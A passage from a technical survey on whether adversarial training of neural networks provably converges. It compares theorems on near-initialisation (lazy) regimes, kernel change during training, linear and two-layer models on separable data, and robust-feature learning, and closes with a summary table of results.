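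Whether a movement of this size keeps the network almost linear depends on the width. With 1,000 units the threshold is 0.79, which is less than 3% of the initial length of a hidden unit's weight vector, about 28. But on an input of length 1, the sum inside the unit typically starts at a size of about 1. A movement of 0.79 could switch a unit on or off if its sum started within 0.79 of zero, as 57% of them do. The proofs of near-linearity require this share to be small. If the same threshold formula holds at 250,000 units, the movement is 0.05 and at most 4% of the units could switch.

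For a very easy task, then, it seems possible to train a network robustly while its weights stay close to their initial values, at widths that a computer can handle. But telling two digits apart is much easier than sorting photographs into ten classes, and the weights may need to move further on harder data.

### Comparison with the existence theorem

Zhang and colleagues use a different scale, with hidden weights of variance 1/m and output weights of ±1/m^(1/3). Multiplying their hidden weights and offsets by √m gives each of them variance 1. This multiplies every output by the same positive number, so it changes no classification. Their movement limit of R/m^(2/3) then becomes

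$$\sqrt m\cdot\frac{R}{m^{2/3}}=\frac{R}{m^{1/6}}$$

which is m^(1/3)·R/C₀ times the limit of Wang and colleagues.

| | Wang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Movement limit per unit, for starting weights of variance 1 | C₀/√m | R/m^(1/6) |
| The same limit for m = 10¹² and C₀ = R = 10 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| Perturbation radius | of order 1/√d | any radius below half the separation of the data |
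| Width | from d^2.4 to an exponential of d^0.24 | above a polynomial in d and (n/ε)^(1/γ), with no upper limit |
| Inputs | any unit vector fixed before the random draw | perturbation balls around separated training inputs |
| Conclusion | every network in the region has an adversarial example at that input | some network in the region fits every ball |

The inputs and perturbations also differ in smaller ways. Zhang and colleagues keep every perturbed input at length 1 with a fixed last coordinate, whereas Wang and colleagues' gradient step can move an input outside this set. The widths overlap once d is large enough, provided the separability γ stays fixed and the number of examples grows like a power of d. The width in the existence theorem is then polynomial in d, so it falls below an exponential of d^0.24.

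Even then the theorems do not conflict. When the labels are ±1, the robust network of Zhang and colleagues has outputs close to ±1. On the scale of Wang and colleagues, these outputs are about ±m^(1/3), or ±10,000 for m = 10¹². No network in the smaller region can have outputs that large, because its output is a random number of order 1 plus a change of at most C₀. The robust network therefore lies outside the region in which Wang and colleagues rule out robustness.

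The size of the output also explains why the attack fails on this network. The random part of the function still has a gradient of about √(d/2), but the attack now has to overcome an output of size m^(1/3). To first order, exploiting the random part alone would take a perturbation of length

$$\frac{m^{1/3}}{\sqrt{d/2}}$$

For CIFAR-10, this exceeds the length of the input once the width passes about 60,000. The trained part of the function, which Zhang and colleagues construct to be robust, is much larger than the random part.

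Both regions belong to the near-initialisation regime when the network is wide enough, since the linearisation error in the larger one shrinks like R²/m^(1/6). Wang and colleagues show that robustness fails when training changes the output by no more than a constant multiple of its random starting value, so their result rules out only part of lazy training.

At practical widths, the larger region is too large to keep the weights usefully close to their initial values. With R = 10 and 10,000 hidden units, R/m^(1/6) is 2.2. The sum inside a unit, including its offset, has a standard deviation of 1.4, so a movement of 2.2 could switch almost 90% of the units on or off for a given input. The existence theorem avoids the objection of Wang and colleagues only by assuming networks far too wide to build.

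### Is the existence assumption invalid?

The objection applies more directly to the two-layer theorem of Gao and colleagues, who assume that the kernel's function space contains a robust function. Their network uses the common scaling, and a typical unit moves by about R/√m, which matches the region that Wang and colleagues consider. Wang and colleagues (2022) write that their theorem "may suggest" that the assumption is incorrect, if one ignores differences such as smooth activations and the paired output weights. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024) go further in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, writing that the 2022 paper showed the assumption to be invalid.

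That overstates the result, because the proof by Wang and colleagues doesn't cover paired networks. It requires a random gradient with respect to the input, with a length of order √d. A paired network's output starts at zero for every input, so this gradient also starts at zero.

A simple construction shows that robust networks can exist close to a paired start. Suppose that a unit vector v separates the two classes by a linear margin τ. Move every unit with a positive output weight by v/√m, and move its copy by −v/√m. This is inside the region with C₀ = 1. On an input x, a pair with starting weights w now contributes

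$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\left[\sigma\!\Big(\langle w,x\rangle+\frac{\langle v,x\rangle}{\sqrt m}\Big)-\sigma\!\Big(\langle w,x\rangle-\frac{\langle v,x\rangle}{\sqrt m}\Big)\right]$$

The ReLU never decreases, so this contribution is zero or has the same sign as ⟨v, x⟩. The network therefore agrees with the linear classifier wherever at least one pair contributes. If m is much larger than d, it is almost certain that every input has a contributing pair. The network then classifies the training data correctly under every perturbation shorter than τ, whatever the dimension.

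Without pairing, the random function remains part of the output, and training has to outweigh it. If each unit moves by c/√m in this way, the trained part of the output is about c⟨v, x⟩/2. At the worst point in a ball of radius ρ, the trained part is at least c(τ − ρ)/2 in the right direction, while an attack can push the random part to about 0.71 + ρ√(d/2) in the wrong direction. For d = 784, ρ = 0.2 and an assumed margin of τ = 0.5, c has to be about 31. The required c grows like √d for a fixed radius. The measured threshold of 25 is similar, but the margin of 0.5 is only an illustration and the match may be a coincidence.

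The construction works only for linearly separable data. For other suitably separated data, the exponentially wide quadratic ReLU networks of Gao and colleagues serve the same purpose. The assumption is therefore true in some cases, but how large R must be for real images remains unknown. The 2022 theorem does not determine this because it holds C₀ fixed as d grows.

Wang, Zhang and Arora also use a paired start in their own analysis. They combine it with very small initial weights, so that the first training step dominates the network's behaviour and takes it out of the lazy regime.

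They also criticise the analysis of Zhang and colleagues for staying in a regime that is "at odds with adversarial robustness". This criticism does not undermine the proof, because the robust network in that analysis lies outside the region the 2022 theorem covers.

### Changes in the kernel during training

Measuring how much the neural tangent kernel changes during training is a more direct test of whether a network stays nearly linear in its weights than measuring robust accuracy. Loo, Hasani and colleagues explain in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* that the kernel stays fixed in the infinite-width limit. If it changes substantially in a finite-width network, the gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights have changed, and linearising the network around its initial weights no longer describes its training.

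*Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) criticises earlier work for examining the kernel only early in adversarial training, and shows that the kernel can change as training continues. The experiments compare ordinary training with several kinds of max-norm adversarial training, including training with the single-step attack and with PGD. The networks train for 200 epochs with weight decay, random cropping and random flips. After each epoch, the experiments compute the kernel on a random sample of the data, because even a single-output kernel for 50,000 images would have 2.5 billion entries.

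Change in the kernel matrix is harder to measure in adversarial training than in ordinary training, because the weights move and the attack also changes the inputs at which the kernel is evaluated. The paper therefore calculates one kernel on the original images and another on adversarial examples. In an exactly linearised network, only the kernel on adversarial examples could change, so a change in the kernel on the original images is the clearer sign that the weights have left the near-initialisation regime.

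One measure compares the kernels from two points in training. A second tracks kernel specialisation, or how the kernel aligns with the learning task during training. The paper also varies how it treats batch normalisation, which none of the two-layer convergence theorems includes.

A practical network whose kernel changes during training does not meet the conditions of these theorems, but their conclusion may still hold for it, since training may reach a low attack loss for other reasons. Kernel theory may also describe some features of adversarial training without explaining the whole run. Fu and Wang's *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (2023) applies it to robust overfitting. Wang, Zhang and Arora cite this work among those that give some theoretical justification for practical remedies such as early stopping.

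### Width, depth and the scale of the starting weights

The scale of the initial weights matters in deeper networks too. In *Robustness in deep learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) study how this scale, width and depth together affect robustness, both inside and outside the lazy regime. They prove that extra width reduces robustness in under-parameterised networks but improves it in over-parameterised ones. They also show that width helps two-layer ReLU networks outside the lazy regime, so the benefit does not depend on the weights staying close to their initial values.

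In the lazy regime, the effect of depth on robustness depends on the initialisation. Depth improves robustness under LeCun initialisation, which gives each weight a variance of one over the number of inputs to its layer. Depth reduces robustness under He initialisation, which doubles that variance, and under the scaling used in neural tangent kernel theory.

The factor of two compounds with depth. A ReLU halves the mean squared signal on average, and He initialisation compensates for this. LeCun initialisation does not, so the signal shrinks by a factor of √2 at every layer and is 32 times smaller after ten layers. The output's response to a perturbation shrinks by the same factor. This may account for some of the benefit of depth, but it would not by itself make the network harder to fool, because dividing all the outputs by 32 leaves the predicted class unchanged.

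These results concern average robustness, which can be far better than worst-case robustness. In the MNIST example, at random initialisation, a perturbation along the gradient changes the output about 28 times as much as a typical random perturbation of the same length. A theorem about average robustness therefore cannot prove that wide networks resist an attack that searches for the worst direction, or that adversarial training will reach a low robust training loss.

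## Can convergence be proved when the weights move far from their start?

The regret proofs keep the weights near their starting values because a wide network is almost linear in its weights there. Other convergence proofs allow the weights to move much further, and some allow them to grow without limit. Instead of near-linearity, these proofs rely on strong assumptions about the data, such as that a hyperplane separates the classes.

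### Linear classifiers

For linear classifiers, the 1/t rate that Charles and colleagues and Feng and Paudice proved for the worst-case loss holds however far the weights move, as long as the linear margin τ is larger than ρ. A small example shows how the radius enters. Suppose every training input is τu or −τu, depending on its label, where u is a unit vector, and let the weights be vu. With the exponential loss e^(−z), which behaves like the logistic loss at large margins, the worst-case loss is e^(−(τ−ρ)v). Starting from v = 0 with a small learning rate η, gradient descent gives after t steps

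$$v\approx\frac{\ln\big(1+(\tau-\rho)^2\eta t\big)}{\tau-\rho},\qquad L_*\approx\frac{1}{1+(\tau-\rho)^2\eta t}$$

When τ = 1 and ηt = 10⁶, v is 13.8 and the loss is 10⁻⁶ without an attack. With an attack of ρ = 0.9, v is 92 and the loss is 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher. The attack makes the loss fall more slowly and the weights grow faster.

Faster growth matters for the direction of the weights, which alone determines how a linear classifier labels its inputs. On realistic data the weights are vu + r, where u is now the direction with the largest margin and r is perpendicular to it. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) studies how r changes when the attack uses Euclidean distance. Once r is long enough, training on the examples shortens it. The attack adds a term proportional to ρ‖r‖² divided by the length of the weights. This term can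 only shorten r further, so the proof can drop the term. Because r stays bounded while v grows, the weights turn towards u.

If r has length 1, the angle between the weights and u is about 1/v, so v has to reach 100 to bring the angle down to 0.01. In the example above, this takes ηt = e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, without an attack, but only about 2 million with ρ = 0.9. Charles and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Gradient descent on adversarial examples reaches a large margin quickly, while ordinary gradient methods may need exponentially many iterations. So may generic adversarial training, which does not specify how the learner fits the perturbed inputs. They leave data that no hyperplane separates, and problems with more than two classes, to future work.

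For attacks in other norms, the weights turn towards the direction with the largest worst-case margin:

$$\max_{\|w\|=1}\;\min_i\;\min_{x'\text{ in the ball around }x_i} y_i\langle w,x'\rangle$$

This direction can differ from the one that ordinary training finds. Suppose the only training input is (3, 1), with label 1. Ordinary training aligns the weights with this input, along (0.95, 0.32). Under a max-norm attack of radius 1.5, that direction has a worst-case margin of 3.16 − 1.5 · 1.26 = 1.26. The direction (1, 0) has a larger worst-case margin, 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, because the attacker can change the second coordinate by more than its value. Adding a weight of 0.1 on that coordinate would raise the margin by 0.1 before the attack, but the attacker could then reduce it by an extra 0.15. Feng and Paudice treat coordinates with zero weight, like this one, separately in their proof, because the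 attacker can exploit any weight placed there, positive or negative.

Under Euclidean attacks, though, every direction's margin shrinks by the same amount ρ, so ordinary and adversarial training end up with the same classifier. Li and Li (2024) point out in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* that ordinary training would then produce a robust classifier given enough time, which does not happen with neural networks. The linear theory gives convergence rates but does little to explain why networks need adversarial training.

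### A nonlinear network on separable data

Mianjy and Arora prove convergence for two-layer leaky ReLU networks of any width, from any bounded starting weights. Their attack is PGD on the reflected loss. They assume that inputs have length at most B and that a hyperplane separates the classes by a linear margin τ > ρ. Each training step draws a fresh example. With output weights of ±1/√m, their Theorem 3.4 needs at most

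$$T=\frac{64\,(B+\rho)^2\,(1+\omega\tau\alpha\varepsilon)}{(\tau-\rho)^2\,\alpha^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

steps, where α is the slope of the leaky ReLU for negative inputs and ω bounds the length of the starting weights. In some round, the expected share of examples that have a β-effective attack (one that succeeds by a clear margin) is then at most 2ε. The width m does not appear.

The argument was first used for the perceptron, the earliest learning algorithm for linear classifiers. It tracks two quantities, the length of the weights and their alignment with one good set of weights, V. In V, each hidden unit's weights point along the separating direction u if its output weight is positive and along −u if it is negative, and V is scaled to have length 1.

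Let $g_t$ be the probability that the network gives to the wrong label at the perturbed input in round t. For the logistic loss, this is also the size of the loss's slope, so it determines how strongly the example pulls on the weights. Every perturbed input still lies at least τ − ρ on the correct side of the hyperplane, and every hidden unit has a slope of at least α. A step therefore raises the alignment ⟨W, V⟩ by at least

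$$\eta\,\alpha\,(\tau-\rho)\,g_t$$

The length of the weights grows more slowly. A confidently correct example barely moves them, and a wrong one pulls against their current direction, so the squared length rises by at most 3η per step. Since the alignment can't exceed the length,

$$\eta\,\alpha\,(\tau-\rho)\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\;\le\;2\omega+\sqrt{3\eta T}$$

If the network kept making mistakes, the left side would grow in proportion to T, but the right side grows only like √T. The average of $g_t$ must therefore fall like 1/√T, which is where the 1/ε² comes from. The argument doesn't require the weights to remain near their start, and it works for any attack that stays within the radius. Mianjy and Arora need the reflected loss only afterwards, to extend the result from the points PGD found to those it missed.

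A larger radius ρ raises the bound on the number of steps through the factor 1/(τ − ρ)². With τ = 1, moving ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 raises this factor from 4 to 100. The term (B + ρ)² adds a little more. For a linear network (α = 1) with B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound goes from about 115,000 steps to 4.6 million. The total number of attack steps grows faster still, because the attack has to take smaller steps as the weights get longer. In the worst case it scales as 1/((τ − ρ)⁴ε⁵), so the same change of radius multiplies it by 625.

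Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that a linear classifier would already solve this problem. They show that the hidden layer does not prevent adversarial training from solving it, but this result is informative only when the units are fairly close to linear, because the theorem counts only β-effective attacks.

The theorem also bounds the error over the whole data distribution, not on a fixed training set. But its assumptions allow the distribution to be uniform over n training examples. Each "fresh" draw then picks one of those examples at random, and the theorem bounds the training error. This bound is weak for showing that the network fits every example, because with ρ = 0.5 the linear bound guarantees an expected error below one example in 1,000 only after about 5 billion steps.

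### Two noisy clusters in high dimension

Wang, Zhang and Arora work with a fixed training set in which a small share of the labels are flipped. Each input is cμ + ξ, where the true class c is 1 or −1, μ is the mean of the positive cluster and ξ is random noise with roughly unit variance in each coordinate. The network has two layers, with ReLU, leaky ReLU or certain smooth units, and its initial weights are paired so that its output starts at exactly zero.

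Their theorem requires, up to constants:

- an input dimension d larger than both n‖μ‖² and n² ln n
- starting weights so small that the first training step swamps them
- a learning rate of at most 1/d²
- an exact worst perturbation in every round after the first
- a radius ρ no larger than ‖μ‖

The cluster means must also be far enough apart for the signal to stand out from the noise. The width is hardly restricted, and for ReLU networks it only has to exceed a multiple of ln n.

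Under these conditions, the worst-case training loss of the last iterate goes to zero. For any target ε, the loss stays below ε after enough steps, so there is no need to save the best round. The network robustly fits all the training examples after a single step, including those with flipped labels.

### Why one step is enough

In the first round the output is zero everywhere, so all perturbations tie, and Wang, Zhang and Arora simply leave the inputs unperturbed. The step then moves each hidden unit along roughly the same vector, with a sign set by its output weight:

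$$S=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i$$

If we ignore the nonlinearity, the network's margin on example k is now proportional to $y_k\langle S,x_k\rangle$. This contains the example's squared length, which is about d, and n − 1 inner products with other examples. These inner products are small in high dimension because independent random vectors are nearly orthogonal.

Suppose n = 100, d = 70,000 and ‖μ‖² = 500, with 10% of the labels flipped and ρ = 0.1‖μ‖ ≈ 2.24. The table gives the approximate size of each contribution to the margin, calculated from the data model.

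| Contribution | Correct label | Flipped label |
|---|---:|---:|
| The example itself | 70,500 | 70,500 |
| Cluster means of the other examples | +40,000 | −40,000 |
| Random noise (typical size) | ±3,200 | ±3,200 |
| Worst perturbation | −7,100 | −7,100 |

When an example's label is flipped, the other examples push the network's output away from that label, but the example's own contribution outweighs theirs and the effect of the attack combined. The network memorises the wrong label because the input points in a direction that hardly any other example shares.

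At ρ = ‖μ‖ the attack would subtract 71,000 and the flipped examples would fail. The theorem allows that radius only because it requires d to exceed n‖μ‖² by a large enough constant factor, which it does not specify. It also depends on the first round being unperturbed, since an attack active from the start would limit the radius to a fixed fraction of ‖μ‖.

### From correct labels to zero loss

The loss can still be high after one step, even though the labels are correct, because the margins are still tiny. Wang, Zhang and Arora explain why the proof can't continue in the obvious way, which is to bound the change in loss at each step by splitting it into a part due to the new weights and a part due to the attack's new choice of input. The second part can be as large as the length of the weights times the distance the perturbed input moves, and that length grows without limit.

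They return to an alignment argument like the one for separable data. Here V points along μ. The final worst-case loss is at most twice the average of the loss's slopes at the worst perturbations, taken over the whole run. Each step should increase the alignment with V in proportion to these slopes. Examples with correct labels increase it, but those with flipped labels decrease it.

The argument therefore needs the slopes to be comparable across examples. If all slopes are equal and 10% of the labels are flipped, the net progress is proportional to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the flipped examples had slopes ten times as large, it would be 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, and the weights would move away from V. This is a real risk because the flipped examples start with smaller margins.

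When the training examples are nearly orthogonal, a step raises an example's margin mostly through that example's own slope. An example that falls behind has a larger slope, so its margin grows faster and catches up. Wang, Zhang and Arora prove by induction that the ratio between any two slopes stays below a constant throughout training, which prevents a flipped minority from ever taking over.

The proof also has to control where the attack moves the inputs, because a perturbed input could in principle have an unfavourable inner product with μ or with another example. The starting weights are small, so after the first step the weights are almost entirely linear combinations of training inputs, and the attack moves inputs along linear combinations of the weights. The perturbed inputs therefore stay within a distance of 1 of the subspace that the training inputs span, however large the attack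 radius is.

### How far this reaches

The training set in Wang, Zhang and Arora's result is linearly separable, although they present the result as one for non-separable data. Noise and flipped labels rule out a perfect classifier on the distribution, but with far fewer training examples than dimensions, a hyperplane can separate almost any labelling of them. In this model it does so by a margin of order √(d/n). Because d must exceed a multiple of n‖μ‖², that margin is well above ‖μ‖, and so above ρ. The proof sketch also describes the training dynamics as nearly linear and close to those of ordinary training. So although the weights leave the near-initialisation regime, the training problem is again one that a linear classifier could solve.

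The over-parameterisation in this theorem comes from the input dimension, not the width. CIFAR-10 does not meet the condition, because with 50,000 training images n² is 2.5 billion, while d is 3,072. Wang, Zhang and Arora have in mind fields such as medicine, where a few patients each provide a great deal of data. Training is also slow in the theorem. With the values in the table, a target loss of 0.1 and every constant set to 1, the bound is about a billion steps, mostly because the learning rate has to be below 1/d².

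Their experiment shows that the behaviour can occur even when the conditions are not met. They trained a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units on 100 synthetic examples, 10% of them with flipped labels, for 1,000 full-batch steps. The attack was 20-step PGD, the starting weights were the defaults in PyTorch (a standard software library), and the learning rate started at 0.1. Robust training accuracy reached 100%, the robust training loss went to zero, and the robust test error settled near the noise rate of 10%.

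In the runs that tracked the loss, d was between 500 and 1,500, well below n² = 10,000. The experiment therefore doesn't meet the theorem's condition on dimension, nor those on starting weights and learning rate, but the outcome is still the same as in the theorem. It was an easy test, though, because with ‖μ‖ = 5 and ρ = 0.5, a perturbation is about 1% of the typical distance between two inputs when d = 1,000. Wang, Zhang and Arora report the same trends on MNIST.

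The theory also shows that a robust fit to the training data does not guarantee robustness on new data. At ρ = ‖μ‖ the worst-case training loss still goes to zero, but the attacker can move the centre of either cluster to the midpoint between them. A second theorem in the same paper proves that every classifier then has a robust test error of at least 50%.

For linear classifiers on the same kind of data, an earlier paper by Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, bounds the clean and robust test error after adversarial training. Wang, Zhang and Arora object that it never shows that the robust training error is small, which makes it "questionable" to speak of overfitting at all. This gap looks repairable, because Chen and colleagues prove that their training data are linearly separable with high probability. If the perturbation radius is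 strictly below the margin, the linear theorems then show that the robust training error becomes small.

### Learning robust features

In the cluster model, adversarial and ordinary training follow nearly the same path, so the model can't explain why adversarial training produces a different network. Li and Li (2024) build a model in which the two methods produce different networks. Each input consists of P patches, like the small regions of an image that a convolutional network processes one at a time. Every class has two feature vectors. The robust feature is strong but appears in few patches, like a cat's ears in a photograph. The non-robust feature is weak but appears in many, like the texture of fur. The attacker's max-norm radius is large enough to erase the non-robust feature but too small to erase the robust one.

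Li and Li study a two-layer convolutional network with a smoothed ReLU, which behaves like z³ near zero. Either the robust or the non-robust features are enough to fit the clean training data, so both robust and non-robust solutions exist. They prove that ordinary training from random weights finds a non-robust solution, while adversarial training finds a robust one.

The reason is a race between two numbers, the strength A with which a unit responds to its robust feature and the strength B with which it responds to the non-robust one. In ordinary training, near the start, they grow roughly as

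$$\Delta A\;\propto\;A^2\sum_{\text{robust patches}}a^3,\qquad \Delta B\;\propto\;B^2\sum_{\text{non-robust patches}}b^3$$

where a and b are the strengths of the features in the patches. In their simulation, one patch has a = 2 and fifteen have b = 1, so the sums are 8 and 15. Because growth is quadratic, a modest advantage becomes decisive. If A and B start equal and these formulas held throughout, B would grow without limit before A had much more than doubled. By then the network fits the data, the loss gradient vanishes, and A stops growing.

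Adversarial training begins in the same way. The attack in this model is a single gradient step on the input, clipped to the radius. While the network's responses are small, its gradient is too small for the attack to do much harm. Once B is large, the attack begins to remove the non-robust feature from the inputs, and B stops growing. The strong feature survives because, with a radius of 1.2, the attacker can reduce a from 2 to no less than 0.8, which lowers its cubed strength from 8 to about 0.5. As a result, A keeps growing and eventually overtakes B. In the simulation, the change came at around epoch 150. Before that, the network had perfect clean test accuracy and zero robust accuracy.

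This is a proof that, with high probability, training from random weights for a number of steps polynomial in d produces a final network that classifies every training example correctly under every perturbation within the radius. The number of filters per class only has to be a power of ln d. The guarantee covers the whole perturbation ball even though training used a single-step attack. None of the regret theorems gives such a guarantee.

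The result holds because the attacker has few options in this model. The features are orthogonal and aligned with the coordinate axes, and each patch contains one feature plus noise. Single-step attacks lead to catastrophic overfitting in real networks but not in this model, so the model lacks whatever causes that failure. Li and Li propose analysing deeper networks and multi-step attacks such as PGD next.

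The paper also tested for the same pattern in real networks. It used altered copies of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN images that keep only what a normally trained network responds to, or only what an adversarially trained one responds to, and measured networks' accuracy on both sets during training. Ordinary training mostly improved accuracy on the first set, and adversarial training shifted the improvement to the second. This agrees with the theory, although the two sets were made using trained networks and so partly build in the distinction they are meant to measure.

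An earlier paper, Allen-Zhu and Li's *Feature Purification* (2020), models each input as a sparse combination of hidden features. In their account, ordinary training gives each hidden unit one useful feature plus a faint mixture of many others. An attacker can exploit the mixture, and adversarial training removes it. Their analysis starts adversarial training from an ordinarily trained network, so it does not prove that adversarial training from random weights reaches a low robust training loss.

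One of their experiments tests the idea in deeper layers. They froze the lower layers of a network at robust weights and trained only the layers above, with 50 epochs of adversarial training, 50 of ordinary training, and then adversarial training again. After the ordinary phase, robust accuracy was 0% even though the frozen layers still computed robust features, so robust lower layers are evidently not enough to protect the layers above them. They stopped the final adversarial phase as soon as accuracy recovered, and found that it had changed the units in the way the theory describes.

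An earlier paper by Li and Li, *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023), is mainly about how networks perform on new data. It starts from the finding that adversarially trained networks can reach more than 80% clean test accuracy with only about 50% robust test accuracy, and it cites Gao and colleagues for the high robust accuracy on the training set. As Wang, Zhang and Arora describe it, the data have one meaningful patch among noisy ones, and the network overfits because it can memorise the noise. This helps explain how a fitted network behaves on new images, but it does not prove in general that adversarial training reaches a low robust training loss from random weights.

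### Exact dynamics in high dimension

Two papers from 2026 precisely describe training paths in simple models, but neither proves that adversarially trained networks converge.

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, studies models whose output depends on the input x only through its inner product with the weights, ⟨w, x⟩, such as linear and logistic regression. The data come from a mixture of two Gaussian classes, each training step uses a new example, and the attacker finds the exact worst perturbation. As the dimension d grows, the randomness of training averages out, and the expected worst-case loss follows the solution of a system of differential equations, with an error that shrinks almost as fast as 1/√d. The result holds until Danskin's theorem first fails, for instance because two perturbations are equally harmful.

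Least squares shows what such a description can reveal. If the prediction error on an example is e, an attacker with radius ρ raises the loss from e²/2 to (|e| + ρ‖w‖)²/2. Suppose e is Gaussian with standard deviation s. Averaging over e and differentiating gives the gradient

$$\Big(1+0.8\,\frac{\rho\|w\|}{s}\Big)\nabla\Big(\frac{s^2}{2}\Big)+\Big(\rho^2+0.8\,\frac{\rho s}{\|w\|}\Big)w$$

where 0.8 stands for √(2/π). The first bracket rescales the learning rate of ordinary least squares. The second is a penalty on large weights. Both change during training, and both depend on the weights only through the ratio ‖w‖/s, which Sabelli identifies as the quantity that governs the dynamics. When this ratio converges, training ends at the solution of an ordinary regression problem with a fixed penalty.

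Sabelli also proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the best weights, even without label noise, whereas ordinary noiseless least squares has such rates. This is because the attacker still creates an error of ρ‖w‖ at a perfect fit, where e is zero, so the training steps do not shrink to zero. This fits the unsettled late training that Liu and colleagues measured in deep networks. But Sabelli analyses a loss averaged over new data, which need not approach zero, and a model with no hidden units to learn features.

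Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, do study a ReLU network, but without any attack during training. It has two hidden units and two training inputs, −1 and 1, with opposite labels. The most robust decision boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from each input. They prove that once gradient descent classifies both inputs correctly, the boundary moves to 0 for almost every start, and that its remaining distance from 0 shrinks only like 1/ln t. The boundary lies at

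$$\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}$$

where w₁ and w₂ are the input weights of the two units and b₁ and b₂ their offsets. The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, and the denominator grows like ln t.

When Smorodinsky and colleagues simulated training from random starts, the numerator was at least 1 in more than 10% of the successful runs. Getting within 0.01 of the best boundary then requires a denominator of about 100, which takes something like e¹⁰⁰ steps. A linear classifier shows the same slow growth without an attack, and Smorodinsky and colleagues prove it for a network with hidden units. They think it "highly improbable" that larger networks would be faster, but their proof does not cover larger networks.

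Robust fitting need not be slow, even though convergence to the optimum is. With the same numerator of 1, the boundary is within 0.5 of the centre once the denominator reaches 2, and the network then fits both perturbation balls for any radius below 0.5. Only the last part of the way to the optimum takes exponentially long. For linear classifiers, a large training radius removes most of that delay. Their analysis leaves open whether it does so for this network, because it does not include an attacker.

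### The convergence theorems side by side

In the table, "any" attack means any rule that keeps the perturbed input inside the ball, and "best" means the bound holds in some round, but not necessarily the last. Three of the theorems for networks with hidden units control the worst case over the whole ball at the end of training. One requires a very small radius, and the other two require data with a very particular structure.

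| Theorem | Network | Data | Attack in training | Width | Iterate | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | linear | linear margin τ > ρ | exact | – | last | worst-case loss |
| *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* | linear | linear margin τ > ρ | exact | – | last | direction of the weights |
| Feng and Paudice | linear | linearly separable under the attack | exact, max norm | – | last | worst-case loss |
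| Wang, Ma and colleagues; Seidman and colleagues | smooth | loss strongly concave in the input | approximate | any | average | gradient of the worst-case loss |
| Gao and colleagues, deep | ReLU, H trained layers, with projection | a robust network exists near the start | any | R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷, and at least d² | best | attack loss |
| Gao and colleagues, two-layer | smooth activation | a robust network exists near the start | any | R⁴/ε² | best | attack loss |
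| Zhang and colleagues | two-layer ReLU | separability γ > 0 | any | polynomial in d and (n/ε)^(1/γ) | best | attack loss |
| Gao, Qin and colleagues | two-layer shifted ReLU | as for Zhang and colleagues | any | polynomial | best | attack loss |
| Li and Telgarsky | two-layer ReLU, stopped early | noisy labels and overlapping balls allowed | exact | about √n | best | worst-case loss, on training and new data |
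| Wang, Shi and colleagues | two-layer ReLU | perturbed inputs never share a direction; minute ρ | none (interval bounds) | polynomial in n and d | last | upper bound on the worst-case loss |
| Mianjy and Arora | two-layer leaky ReLU | linear margin τ > ρ | PGD on the reflected loss | any | best | share of examples with a β-effective attack |
| Wang, Zhang and Arora | two-layer, ReLU or smooth | two noisy clusters, d far above n | exact after the first round | about ln n for ReLU | last | worst-case loss |
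| Li and Li | two-layer convolutional, smoothed ReLU | patches with robust and non-robust features | one gradient step | a power of ln d | last | worst-case training error |
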